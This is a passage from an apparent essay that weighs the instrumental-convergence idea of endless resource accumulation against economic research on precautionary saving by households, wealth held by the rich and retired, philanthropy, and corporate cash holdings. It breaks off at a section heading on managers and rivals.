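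Such a household fits the no-stopping-point prediction, but it keeps accumulating because it is patient enough to prefer higher spending later, not as a precaution. Carroll and Shanker point out that income risk hardly matters to someone very rich, because wages pay for so little of their spending. A more extreme household would like its spending to grow faster than the interest rate. Carroll and Toche call such people "pathologically patient," since they would hoard any extra money to spend even more in the distant future. These models all assume very long lives. A household that expects to retire and die has reasons to spend its wealth that the formula leaves out.

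If a worker takes a permanent pay cut and leaves her savings alone, her savings rise relative to her income, so she may appear to be accumulating even though she has put nothing aside. An individual target therefore requires a stricter condition, which Carroll and Shanker call *strong growth impatience*. Under this condition, the desired growth of spending divided by the actual growth of income must average less than 1 across possible income shocks.

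By quadrupling the variance of lasting income shocks, Carroll and Shanker construct a population that satisfies the ordinary condition but fails the strict one. No individual has a target ratio of savings to income, yet total savings still settle into a stable proportion to total income. This happens because the people whose ratios climb highest are those whose incomes have shrunk, so they contribute little to the totals.

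### How much wealth is precautionary?

Researchers agree that people save against risk but disagree widely about how much. One approach compares households with more and less predictable incomes. In *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1995), Carroll and Samwick used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of the same American families, to estimate how wealth varied with income uncertainty. They then simulated what households would own if everyone's income were as safe as that of the safest group, and attributed between 39 and 46 percent of the wealth in their sample to differences in uncertainty. The 1998 journal version gave a range of 32 to 50 percent. Since even the safest group faces some risk, these figures exclude saving against the risk that everyone shares.

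The 1995 and 1998 rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked households directly how much they thought they needed in savings for emergencies and other unexpected events. Kennickell and Lusardi (2004), in *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, found that nearly every household wanted some reserve. The median desired reserve was only 14 percent of a normal year's income, or about seven weeks' worth. Together, the desired reserves came to about 8 percent of all household net worth and 20 percent of financial wealth.

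The distribution of answers barely changed between 1995 and 1998, although stock and house prices rose sharply. This is some evidence against the worry, drawn from Simon's work, that people's idea of "enough" rises with every good year. But the question covered only emergencies, and the same people may well have raised their hopes for a house or a comfortable retirement.

Some of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from how they were defined. Kennickell and Lusardi divided desired reserves by total wealth, much of which belongs to rich households that hold only a small part of their wealth as reserves. Precaution can therefore explain a small share of the nation's savings even if it explains a large share of a typical family's. Carroll and Samwick also used the wealth people actually held, while Kennickell and Lusardi used the amount people said they needed. Respondents may think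 only of small mishaps, or may name a sum they would like but don't plan to save.

Comparisons between households with different incomes are also biased, though not always in the same direction. Cautious people may choose secure jobs and also save more, which hides the effect of risk. Kennickell and Lusardi say this may be why a 1988 study by Jonathan Skinner found no extra saving in risky occupations. Recessions also hide the effect, because they drain the savings of the people most exposed to unemployment. Many researchers analyze the logarithm of wealth, which forces them to drop everyone with a net worth of zero or less. In 1998 that was 9 percent of American households, probably including some of those at greatest risk.

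Including business owners raises estimates of how much households save against income risk. Their incomes are unpredictable and they hold a lot of wealth, but much of it is the business itself, which they would need even if their profits never varied. *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri, 2007) cites American research in which the link between risk and wealth nearly disappeared when business owners were excluded. This weakens the case for the highest estimates.

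Business owners want larger reserves than other people. In Kennickell and Lusardi's data, the median owner wanted $10,000, compared with $5,000 for working-age employees and $7,600 for people aged 62 or over who owned no business. Owners and older people made up 35 percent of households but accounted for 65 percent of all desired reserves. Older people have less reason to worry about wages, so much of their caution presumably concerns illness and long life. Some members of both groups hold far more wealth than their desired reserves can explain.

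Estimates of precautionary savings based on people's own income forecasts tend to be low. Kennickell and Lusardi list several that range from 2 to 8 percent of household wealth. People may know about income changes that look unpredictable to an economist, such as a planned career break, so measures based on past incomes can overstate risk. Ventura and Horioka cite a 2019 literature survey that found convincing evidence of a precautionary motive but no consensus on its size. The low estimates are probably more accurate for total wealth, because the high ones seem to depend heavily on who is in the sample.

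### Do people return to their targets?

To tell whether households stop accumulating at some point, we need to know what they do when they have more than they need, and even an accurate figure for precautionary savings wouldn't show that. One test is how much of a windfall they spend. A household that could see the future perfectly would spread a windfall over the rest of its life and spend no more than about 5 percent of it in the first year. Carroll's simulated buffer-stock savers spend about a third, because the windfall puts them above their target wealth.

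Carroll describes two historical windfalls. In 1950 the US government made unexpected payments to some veterans who held life insurance policies, and the veterans seem to have spent between 30 and 50 cents of each dollar. Some Israelis who received reparations from Germany in 1957 and 1958 spent about 20 cents. The reparations were typically worth a year's income, and the buffer-stock model predicts that people spend a smaller share of a larger windfall. These results fit that model much better than perfect foresight, though people who lack self-control would also spend windfalls quickly.

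Jappelli and colleagues ran a more direct test. In its 2002 and 2004 household surveys, the Bank of Italy asked people how much they needed in savings for unexpected events, a question similar to the one in the American survey. The researchers treated the answer as the household's target and compared it with the household's income and wealth. They then checked whether households above their targets spent more, as the model requires. The sample contained 5,911 observations of households headed by someone aged 20 to 50, the ages at which buffer-stock behavior seemed most likely.

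In simulations of the model, each extra euro above a household's target was associated with about 62 cents of extra spending. A version adjusted to Italian incomes gave 46 cents. In the survey data, the figure was 1.2 cents.

The result held up under every check. Giving property less weight, in case people couldn't easily spend it, raised the estimate to at most 1.7 cents. The self-employed and the under-30s, who seemed more likely to keep a buffer, behaved like everyone else. So did people who were willing to give up more of a 5,000-euro lottery prize to receive it a year early, a sign of impatience. Following the same households over time gave an estimate of 0.7 cents. Errors in the data could explain the result only if they made up more than 95 percent of the variation in recorded resources, and checks on the survey suggest they make up less than 20 percent.

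These Italians' savings weren't returning to the amounts they had said they needed for emergencies, but that doesn't mean they would have kept saving forever. Someone with more than enough for emergencies may still have less than they want for retirement. The same money can serve both purposes, since retirement savings can be spent in an emergency. Jappelli and colleagues conclude that young Italians are less impatient, relative to their prudence, than the buffer-stock model assumes.

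American evidence is more favorable to the model, at least for younger people. In *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, Carroll and Samwick found that wealth rose with income uncertainty, but by less than it would if people started saving for retirement early. They concluded that Americans act like buffer-stock savers for most of their working lives. Carroll's simulations suggest that people switch to saving for retirement at around 50, and he cites others' estimates of 40 to 45. However, in *The Importance of Precautionary Motives for Explaining Individual and Aggregate Saving*, Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes found that a model of lifetime saving, with uncertain earnings, medical bills and length of life, matched American wealth better than a buffer-stock model did. A household may therefore have a target for emergency savings and still build up wealth for decades for other purposes.

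### Credit and benefits in place of savings

A household that can borrow in a bad year needs less savings. Carroll compared simulated households that couldn't borrow with others that could borrow up to 30 percent of a year's income. Both groups could count on half their normal income if they lost their jobs. Being able to borrow lowered average savings from 0.28 of a year's income to slightly below zero, and 61 percent of the households that could borrow were in debt at any given time. But they spent about 36 percent of a windfall on average, the same share as households that couldn't borrow. They still kept a safety margin, but it was largely unused credit. Wealth data don't include unused credit, so they understate how many people keep a reserve.

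Easier credit may also explain why Americans came to save less. In *Dissecting Saving Dynamics*, Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer (2019) fitted a buffer-stock model to the US personal saving rate, using measures of household wealth, credit conditions and unemployment expectations. The model accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in the saving rate. In the model, the long decline between the mid-1970s and 2007 comes from the loosening of credit after financial deregulation. The saving rate doubled during the recession that followed. The fall in house and share prices explains most of that rise in the model, followed by fear of unemployment and then tighter credit. Carroll and colleagues caution that uncertainty may itself have driven prices down, in which case the model understates the importance of uncertainty.

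Benefits can also replace savings, and the extent depends on the program's rules. Suppose the household in the two-period example faces a worse risk and will earn either 20 or 150. Without help, it saves about 26. If an insurance program pays it 30 in a bad year regardless of its savings, its later income becomes 50 or 150, and it saves 11.2 as before. Suppose instead that the program tops up the household's total resources to 50. Any savings below 30 then reduce the benefit by the same amount, leaving the household no better off in a bad year. If it can't borrow, its best choice is to save nothing.

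Kennickell and Lusardi note that many American welfare programs have means tests, and they draw on 1995 work by Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes on how such programs discourage saving. Because of these rules, a low-income household may be right to hold almost no savings even though it faces serious risks. Relatives and friends who can help in an emergency also reduce the need for savings.

People also don't necessarily save against every kind of risk. Carroll and Shanker cite a 1991 result by Angus Deaton that impatient people who can't borrow, and whose income changes are all permanent, end up with no savings at all. Savings can support a family through a few months without work, but they can only delay the adjustment to a permanently lower wage.

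Many households have little or no cushion. Carroll calculated that 20.5 percent of American households headed by someone aged 25 to 50 who wasn't self-employed had negative wealth, excluding housing, in 1995, and another 2.5 percent had exactly zero. Others have wealth they can't easily spend. Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner called them the "wealthy hand-to-mouth" in 2014. A couple might own a house and have a good pension but be unable to pay for a new boiler. Selling a house quickly can mean accepting a low price, and Americans usually pay a penalty for taking money out of a retirement account before the age of 59½.

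Among working-age Americans without a business, 48 percent had less in financial assets than they said they needed for emergencies, but only 17 percent had a net worth below that amount. So at least 31 percent had enough wealth but not in a form they could readily use. In Italy, 75 percent of households had too little in financial assets and 28 percent had too little net worth, so at least 47 percent were in the same position. Much of what these households have accumulated is tied to a particular purpose, such as living in the house or retiring. The prediction of a surplus holds less well for them if we count only the general-purpose resources that the thesis is about.

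## Rich and retired households that keep accumulating

In the buffer-stock model, a household that is patient enough never reaches a target stock. Rich and retired people are the most likely real examples. Many own more than they seem likely to spend, and either keep adding to it or draw it down very slowly.

### Saving rates and lifetime income

High earners save a larger share of their income than low earners, but this could be because some of them are only briefly rich. A salesman who has a record year, for example, will save much of the extra for leaner ones. Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that people with high and low long-run incomes save the same share. To test this, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, sorted American households by signs of long-run income that one good year barely affects, such as education, spending and earnings from earlier years.

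Saving rates rose with long-run income on nearly every measure. The table gives typical rates for households headed by someone in their forties, based on data from the Survey of Consumer Finances. Each rate is the yearly change in net worth between 1983 and 1989 as a percentage of income.

| Place in the income distribution | Sorted by average income in 1982 and 1988 | Sorted by income predicted from 1982 |
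|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 1 | 2 |
| Middle fifth | 11 | 11 |
| Top fifth | 24 | 25 |
| Top 5 percent | 37 | 40 |
| Top 1 percent | 51 | 46 |

The figures for the very top are rough, because the sample had fewer than 200 households in the top 5 percent. When Dynan and colleagues left out business owners, the top 5 percent still saved 49 percent of their income, so business owners don't explain the pattern. The gap may also have widened since. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) found that saving by the top 1 percent has surged since the 1980s and that it financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008.

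### Saving by not selling

These rates count a rise in the price of a house or a share as saving, so a couple who spend their whole income still count as saving if their shares go up. In another survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, Dynan and colleagues could separate out gains on homes and financial assets. The gains made little difference for most households, but they raised the saving rate of the top fifth from about 14 to 19 percent. Even without these gains, the top fifth saved far more than the bottom fifth, which saved about 1 percent.

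Capital gains matter more in Norway, where Andreas Fagereng and colleagues used government records to compare households with different amounts of wealth. They found that the saving rate was roughly the same across most of the wealth distribution when they left out capital gains. It rose steeply with wealth when they included them, because richer households kept assets that were rising in price. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one ranks people by income and the other by wealth. But the Norwegian result suggests that a good deal of accumulation at the top comes from not selling assets as they gain value.

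Wealth that grows passively is weaker evidence of a drive to acquire. Omohundro's chess robot actively acquires money and computers, whereas a shareholder whose fortune doubles while she does nothing may simply have had no reason to sell. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll 2000) makes a similar point about Bill Gates, whose fortune the press then put at $40 billion. At a return of 10 percent, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop it growing. Buying paintings or houses wouldn't have helped, because they are assets too.

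### Wealth as a final goal

In the standard life-cycle model, people save to pay for their own later spending. The version by Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes comes close to the average wealth of American households. Carroll showed that it does so only because it gives the median household too much wealth and the richest 1 percent far too little, and the two errors cancel out. When Carroll made the simulated households value the future as much as the present, their wealth still fell well short of what the richest 1 percent own.

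Rich people also make little use of annuities, which pay an income for life and so suit anyone who wants to spend everything before dying. Counting Social Security and home equity as annuities, Carroll found that the average household over 65 held about 55 percent of its wealth in annuities, compared with 10 percent for the richest 1 percent. Someone who fears a huge medical bill might sensibly avoid annuities because they are hard to turn back into cash. But the wealth of the richest 1 percent did not noticeably decline in old age.

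The richest households don't seem to save mainly for their heirs. Only 4 percent of them listed leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Among Americans who died in 1982 and owed estate tax, those without children were about as wealthy as those with children. Carroll concluded that the rich must value wealth for itself or for something it brings while they hold it, such as status or power.

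In Carroll's simplest example, a person divides lifetime wealth *w* between spending *c* and wealth kept, *w* − *c*. Their satisfaction is

−1/*c* + ln(1 + *w* − *c*).

If a person with lifetime wealth *w* spends *c*, one more unit spent is worth 1/*c*², and one more unit kept is worth 1/(1 + *w* − *c*). The person does best where the two are equal, which gives *c*² + *c* = 1 + *w*. Anyone with a lifetime wealth of 1 or less spends all of it.

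| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The share of wealth that people keep approaches 100 percent as they get richer. Everyone in the table has the same tastes, and the result doesn't depend on anyone being especially greedy. It only requires that the appeal of owning more fade more slowly than the appeal of spending more. In *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, Francis (2007) simulated an economy in which some people want wealth for its own sake, and the resulting distribution of wealth was about as unequal as the American one.

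The economist Joan Robinson complained that this kind of explanation is circular, because we can explain any behavior by assuming that people enjoy it. Carroll answers with testimony from the rich, such as the oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, who called money a way of keeping score. But quotations from famous plutocrats are hardly a representative sample. Dynan and colleagues held a more cautious version of Carroll's view, that the saving rates of the top few percent were hard to explain unless people either wanted to leave bequests or valued wealth itself.

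### Why retired people spend slowly

Most retired people aren't rich, and many have a practical reason to hold on to their money. According to VoxEU, American retirees face unusually large risks because Social Security replaces only about 45 percent of their earlier income and they have almost no insurance against nursing home costs.

*Why do the Elderly Save?* (De Nardi, French and Jones, 2009) estimates how much medical costs affect saving by single retirees. In its model, average out-of-pocket medical costs rise from $1,100 a year at age 75 to $9,200 at 95, and a 95-year-old in the top fifth by income pays $15,800. The median wealth of this top fifth falls from $170,000 to $130,000 between ages 74 and 84, much as it does in the data. Without medical costs, the model predicts it would fall to $60,000.

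The unpredictability of the bills explains little of this saving. Making the bills predictable while keeping the same average barely changed median wealth, partly because public programs cover people whose bills have used up their savings. These retirees save mostly for large costs they can see coming, and their main uncertainty is whether they will live long enough to face them.

Retired people also look thriftier than they are, because the rich tend to live longer. As poorer people die, the average wealth of the survivors goes up even if each of them is spending down their savings. De Nardi and colleagues calculated that ignoring this effect would hide more than half of the decline in wealth among the 74-year-olds in their sample.

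Couples hold on to more wealth than single people. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, found that couples in the top third by income kept getting richer until almost 90, as long as both partners were alive. Couples usually hold some of their wealth in their home, which they can't easily sell in pieces to cover expenses. If they stay put while home prices rise, their wealth grows without any decision to save. Yet in the same data, the wealth of people who started out as homeowners tended to grow more slowly than that of other people, which the researchers called surprising. They didn't model housing separately, so some of the saving they attribute to a desire to leave bequests could come from a wish to stay in a familiar house.

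### Separating the motives

The same dollar of a retiree's savings can pay for a nursing home or, if nobody needs one, go to the children, so it is hard to say what the savings are for. In the model of couples and singles, removing medical costs lowers average wealth by 3.1 percent, and removing the wish to leave bequests lowers it by 14.8 percent. Removing both lowers it by 42.5 percent, far more than the sum of the two, because either motive alone is enough reason to keep much of the money. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since two unrelated goals are both served by holding the same savings.

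What couples do with their money when one spouse dies is more direct evidence of why they save. A couple's net worth drops by $160,000 on average when the first spouse dies, mostly because money goes to heirs other than the survivor. A couple saving only for the survivor's medical bills would have left everything to the survivor. De Nardi and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of couples save more for bequests than for medical costs, while 62 percent of singles save more for medical costs.

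Researchers can also compare people with and without children. Dynan and colleagues found no sign that working-age parents save more than childless people with the same income, and if anything the childless saved slightly more. Among retirees, De Nardi and colleagues found only small and statistically insignificant differences in how fast the two groups' wealth grew. This is some of the better evidence for goal-independence, but it isn't decisive. Parents may give money to their children while alive, which can look like spending, and childless people may have a niece or a charity in mind. Both groups also want to be looked after in old age, which gives them a shared reason to save.

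### Means or end

Continued saving supports instrumental convergence only if people want the wealth for what it can do. Someone who values a large fortune for its own sake is pursuing a final goal, so their saving isn't evidence of instrumental reasoning. Someone who saves because they might someday need the money for something they can't yet name is doing what the thesis predicts. Saving to gain power also fits, since power is useful for many ends. People who save for status also use money as a means, but it brings them status only if they are richer than others, so we can infer little from their saving about an agent with no rivals to impress.

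According to Carroll, all of these motives lead to nearly the same saving, so we can't use saving rates to tell them apart. The bequest estimates have the same problem, because the formula that De Nardi and colleagues use for the satisfaction of leaving an estate has almost the same form as Carroll's formula for the satisfaction of owning wealth. In the data, someone who likes being rich until they die would look like someone saving for their heirs.

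A better test would be whether people spend more when a need goes away. Good insurance against nursing-home costs should lead someone who was saving for those costs to spend more, and should matter much less to someone who just likes having the money. The model simulations suggest that ordinary retirees would respond strongly to such insurance if they had no wish to leave bequests. The test would reveal little about the very rich, because their medical bills are small relative to their wealth.

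### Giving it away

Some rich people deliberately reverse their accumulation. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010, and its signatories promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. Buffett (2010), in *My Philanthropic Pledge*, promised to give more than 99 percent of his, explaining that spending more than 1 percent on his family would not make them happier.

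Most of the original Giving Pledge signatories have become richer. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), 57 American individuals, couples and families signed in 2010, and 32 of them were still billionaires in 2025. Those 32 had 166 percent more wealth than in 2010 after inflation, and only three had become poorer. Another seven had dropped below a billion dollars largely because of their giving. Among living signatories from 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half their wealth. They had donated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

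The institute campaigns for higher taxes on the wealthy. It measures giving by dividing a person's gifts by the sum of their gifts and present wealth, which lowers the scores of people who gave early and whose remaining wealth then grew. Someone who gave away half of a $2 billion fortune in 2010, and then saw the other half grow to $4 billion, would score only 20 percent. The pledge also allows people to wait until they die to give. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, the institute counted eight who fulfilled the pledge, though some estates were still unsettled. Chuck Feeney gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while alive.

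People can give on this scale without signing anything. George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 percent of his fortune, compared with 30 percent for Buffett, according to Forbes estimates cited by Fortune (2026). Even a very large gift can be a small share of a fortune. Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026, which John (2026) put at less than 0.3 percent of his stake.

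A philanthropist who delays giving may be reasoning instrumentally, since a fortune that grows will pay for larger gifts later. But the same reasoning applies every year, so it never gives them a reason to stop waiting. Large gifts at death don't prove that charity was the purpose all along. *Utility from Accumulation* argues that people who enjoy holding wealth tend to save more and, in the long run, give more.

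Donated money also isn't always spent. The 2010 signatories have donated about $206 billion, around 80 percent of it to private foundations, which can keep it invested for years and must themselves choose between spending it and building an endowment.

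## Why companies hold cash

Companies are in some ways easier to study than households. They don't retire or leave money to children, and listed companies publish detailed accounts. Most companies seek profit, so they are a poor test of whether agents accumulate resources regardless of their goals. But they differ greatly in size, risk and access to credit, which makes them useful for studying what leads an agent to build up reserves or to stop.

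A company's cash normally includes bank deposits and securities it can sell quickly, such as Treasury bills. *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues, 1999) examined publicly traded US companies between 1971 and 1994, excluding utilities and financial firms. The median company held cash worth about 6.5 percent of its other assets. The mean was 17 percent, because some companies held far more.

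### What one more dollar is worth

Cash is expensive to hold. It earns less than assets that are harder to sell, and the government taxes the interest twice, first as company income and again when it reaches shareholders. Managers may also misuse it. But a company that runs short of cash has to sell assets, raise outside money, or cut its investment or dividends. Opler and colleagues argue that a company run for its shareholders should add cash until the next dollar costs as much to hold as it saves.

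Suppose that a company will need somewhere between zero and *M* dollars next year, with every amount equally likely. Each dollar it holds costs it *c*, and each dollar it is short costs it *k*. The chance that it will need the *x*th dollar is 1 − *x*/*M*, so that dollar saves *k*(1 − *x*/*M*) on average. The best reserve is the point where this equals *c*:

*x* = *M*(1 − *c*/*k*).

The table shows the best reserve when each dollar costs 2 cents to hold.

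| Cost of each dollar short | Company that may need up to $100 million | Company that may need up to $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cents | $60 million | $120 million |
| 20 cents | $90 million | $180 million |

A company with less predictable needs should hold more cash, and one that can raise money cheaply should hold none. If holding cash cost nothing, the best reserve would rise to *M* and stop there, because the company has no use for more. An extra dollar beyond *M* would make no difference, so the company would have no reason to seek it or give it back. By contrast, the agent with a logarithmic benefit in the earlier calculation could always gain a little from another unit.

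Some economists think many companies are roughly in that position. According to the *financing hierarchy* theory, a company pays for investment out of its profits first and borrows if they run out. It sells new shares only as a last resort, because investors suspect that managers sell shares when they are overpriced. Spare profits repay debt or pile up as cash. If cash is free to hold, an extra dollar of it is worth as much to shareholders as a dollar less of debt. The company then has no target for cash, and the amount it holds rises and falls with the profit left over after investment.

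### Transactions and precaution

In the 1930s, John Maynard Keynes distinguished two reasons to hold cash. The first is the transactions motive: a company keeps cash to pay its bills because turning other assets into cash costs money. Some of those costs, such as lawyers' and bankers' fees, are fixed, so it makes sense to raise money rarely and in large amounts. Larger companies should therefore need less cash relative to their size.

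Like a household with an uncertain income, a company saves as a precaution, but it is also protecting its future investments. Outside investors know less about a project than its managers do, so they offer less for the company's shares. If they offer too little, the managers may drop a good project. Heavy debt has a similar effect, since much of the gain from a new investment may go to existing lenders. These problems are probably worst for companies that do a lot of research, which outsiders find hard to judge.

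The evidence fits both motives. We calculate from estimates by Opler and colleagues that a company 100 times larger than an otherwise similar one would hold about 18 percent less cash relative to its other assets. In 1994, companies with an investment-grade credit rating held about 40 percent less than similar companies without one. The quarter of companies with the most cash spent an average of 5.5 percent of their sales on research and development, compared with 1.5 percent for the quarter with the least. Companies in industries with erratic cash flows also held more cash.

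*The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (Graham and Leary, 2017) shows that these patterns are old, using company accounts going back to 1920. Among companies on the New York Stock Exchange, small size, volatile cash flow and good investment prospects were each associated with larger cash reserves in at least seven of nine decades. Regulated companies such as utilities, which have steadier incomes, held less cash than others throughout the century.

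The years before and during the Second World War allow a test of whether companies hold cash for everyday business or as a precaution. Average cash holdings rose to about 25 percent of assets by the mid-1940s. Companies were selling much more relative to their assets, so they may have needed larger balances for everyday business. They had also just been through the Depression and faced a war, which gave them reason to be cautious.

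A tax introduced in 1936 helps identify which companies found outside money expensive. For two years, the US government taxed profits that companies kept instead of paying out, at higher rates for those that kept a larger share. A company could avoid the tax by paying dividends, but might then have to raise the money again from investors. Companies that paid the highest rates probably expected raising money to be expensive. Graham and Leary found that companies short of outside finance, judged by their tax rate and other signs such as small size, built up cash 35 to 73 percent faster than others between 1936 and 1945. Companies whose sales grew fastest relative to their assets did not build up cash faster than the rest. This pattern fits holding cash as a precaution better than holding it for everyday transactions, though companies with good access to finance also added a lot of cash.

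### Saving by companies that struggle to borrow

If companies save because outside money is expensive, those that can raise it cheaply should not need to save in good years. In *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2021) repeated and extended a test of this idea they first published in 2004. They sorted US manufacturers into those likely to have trouble raising money ("financially constrained") and those likely to find it easy. They then estimated how many cents of each extra dollar of cash flow a company saved as cash.

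The table gives both sets of estimates for 1971 to 2000. Commercial paper is short-term debt that large companies sell to investors.

| Sign of being constrained | Constrained, 2004 | Unconstrained, 2004 | Constrained, repeated | Unconstrained, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payouts to shareholders | 5.9 | −0.7 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Small size | 6.2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| No bond rating | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
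| No commercial paper rating | 5.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Constrained companies saved more on every measure, although the gap was small for bond ratings when the researchers repeated the test. They then extended the data to 2019 and added two more measures of constraint. The difference remained clear on five of the six measures but was weak for payouts, perhaps because share buybacks have made payouts a poorer guide to whether a company is short of money.

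When Almeida and colleagues changed their method in response to a statistical criticism, they found that unconstrained companies also saved some of their cash flow, though less than constrained ones. This doesn't fit the theory well, because unconstrained companies should have had no precautionary reason to save. An earlier version of the research, Almeida, Campello and Weisbach's *Corporate Demand for Liquidity*, found that constrained companies saved a larger share of their cash flow during recessions, as we would expect if they were worried about running out.

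A company can also arrange a credit line, a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount on request. Campello, summarizing research on corporate liquidity for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that companies without credit lines hold significantly more cash. Companies with unused lines still hold some, perhaps partly because a bank can cancel a line when the company needs it most, as Opler and colleagues point out. Credit lines total trillions of dollars, so cash figures understate companies' reserves, just as wealth data understate those of households.

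Other forms of protection don't seem to replace cash. Companies can use financial contracts called derivatives to insure against changes in prices or interest rates. Opler and colleagues found that, among 216 large companies in 1994, heavy users of derivatives held somewhat more cash than the rest. The evidence for this was weak, and companies that worry about risk may both use more derivatives and hold more cash.

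### Do companies return to a target?

In 1996 the carmaker Chrysler agreed with the investor Kirk Kerkorian to return any cash above $7.5 billion to shareholders. Few companies state a target so plainly, so researchers usually have to infer one from what companies do. Opler and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical company with Chrysler's characteristics would have held about $1.2 billion in 1994. Chrysler held $5.1 billion that year, and the limit it later agreed to was even higher.

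If companies have target cash levels, an unusual rise in cash should tend to reverse. Opler and colleagues tested this on 10,441 companies with at least five years of data. When a typical company's ratio of cash to other assets rose by 10 percentage points, it fell by about 2.4 points the following year. But this could also happen without a target, because a more ordinary year often follows a very profitable one.

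They therefore compared the two theories directly in 1,048 companies with complete records from 1971 to 1994. They estimated each company's target in three ways: from its average cash holdings over the previous five years, from its size and its industry's risk, and from a longer list of characteristics. Companies closed between 21 and 33 percent of the gap between their cash and their target each year. Jappelli and colleagues found a much weaker tendency to move toward the target among Italian households. But the comparison isn't exact, since the households named their own targets and researchers estimated the companies'.

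The financing hierarchy explained changes in cash about as well as the target theory did. Distance from the target explained 8 to 14 percent of the variation in yearly changes in cash, and the company's surplus or shortage of funds explained 13 percent. Together they explained 21 to 27 percent, so each theory seems to explain some variation that the other doesn't. All 1,048 companies had survived for 24 years, so the sample may exclude companies that managed their cash badly.

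Companies' behavior above their cash targets is evidence against a firm stopping point. Each dollar of surplus or shortage changed a company's cash by 12 to 17 cents if it was below its target, and by 24 to 36 cents if it was above. Opler and colleagues think managers let cash pile up when business is good because they care too much about precaution. But the estimate covers shortages too, so companies above their targets used more of their cash when money was short, as they would if they were holding it as a reserve.

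Large reserves often lasted for years. Among companies that entered the top quarter for excess cash for the first time, 56 percent were still there a year later and 39 percent after five years. Companies with more excess cash also spent only slightly more on buildings and equipment. Average excess cash was about 1 percent of other assets in the lowest of four groups and 58 percent in the highest, but this spending was less than 1.5 percentage points higher in the highest group. When companies lost a large amount of excess cash quickly, the main cause was operating losses.

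Graham and Leary suggest that companies either follow their cash targets loosely or let their cash drift within a range. In models with such a range, raising or paying out money has a cost, so a company waits until its cash reaches the upper or lower limit before acting. We could therefore watch a company accumulate cash for years before it reached its upper limit and stopped.

Changes in carrying cost should also move these limits. When interest rates rise, a company loses more by keeping money in an account that pays no interest. Graham and Leary found that companies as a group held less cash when this cost was high. But the link disappeared when they compared changes from one year to the next, and the cost explained little of the rise and fall in cash holdings over the century. A company's current profits and investment spending mattered much more. This is only modest support for the idea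 that agents stop accumulating resources because holding them becomes expensive.

### Newcomers with more cash

*Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash* (Bates, Kahle and Stulz, 2009) reports that average cash holdings rose from 10.5 percent of total assets in 1980 to 23.2 percent in 2006. By then, the average company could have paid off all its debts with cash. The increase might suggest that companies keep raising the amount of cash they consider enough.

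Bates and colleagues attribute much of the rise in cash holdings to precaution. Companies' cash flows had become riskier and they were doing more research. They also held less inventory and fewer unpaid customer bills, both of which a company can turn into cash in an emergency.

Graham and Leary showed that the rise came from new companies, not from existing ones adding to their reserves. After 1980, many small technology and health companies joined the Nasdaq stock exchange with large amounts of cash and often no profits. They raised the average, while the typical company's own cash fell relative to its assets between 1980 and 2000. Much of that fall came in new companies' first four years on the market, as they spent the cash they had brought. Among 66 companies with at least 80 years of records, cash was stable from 1970 to 2000 and then rose slightly.

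Relative to their assets, US companies as a group held about as much cash in 2014 as in the 1920s, and much less than in the 1940s. Relative to companies' market value, total cash stayed between about 4 and 8 percent for the last 50 years of the data. A small drug developer with $200 million in the bank and no product is holding enough for several years of planned spending. That money exceeds what the company needs this year, but hardly exceeds what it expects to need before it has anything to sell.

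### Profits kept abroad

Companies sometimes accumulate cash because moving it is expensive. Until the end of 2017, the United States generally taxed a company's foreign business profits only when the company brought them home. If a subsidiary earned $100 in a country with a 10 percent tax, it paid $10 there. The US rate was 35 percent, with credit for foreign tax already paid, so the American parent would owe roughly another $25 when it brought the rest home. The company could put off that bill by leaving the money abroad.

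*Why do firms hold so much cash?* (Foley, Hartzell and colleagues, 2006) found that companies facing larger tax bills of this kind held more cash, and held it in the subsidiaries where the bill would be highest. A tax burden one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.9 percent higher ratio of cash to other assets, or about 10.8 percent instead of 10 percent. The effect was stronger in technology companies and in those with easy access to finance at home, which could leave the money where it was.

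Taxes may explain more of the growth after 2000, when total corporate cash rose along with measures of the tax incentive to hold it. *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle* (Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, 2012) found that unusually high cash holdings grew only among US multinationals in that decade. But the tax can't easily account for the growth after the financial crisis. *Is there a U.S. high cash holdings puzzle after the financial crisis?* (Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, 2013) estimated how much cash companies would have held if they had behaved like similar companies in the late 1990s. The amount held beyond this estimate grew by 87 percent from before the crisis to after it. It grew no more in the United States than in other advanced countries, and the US growth was concentrated among highly profitable companies.

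Cash held for tax reasons is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. The company keeps it because releasing it would trigger a tax, and under different rules might have paid it to shareholders years earlier. Such a tax can make an agent accumulate more than it has any use for. A tax on keeping money, like the one in 1936, encourages the agent to release it.

### Managers and rivals

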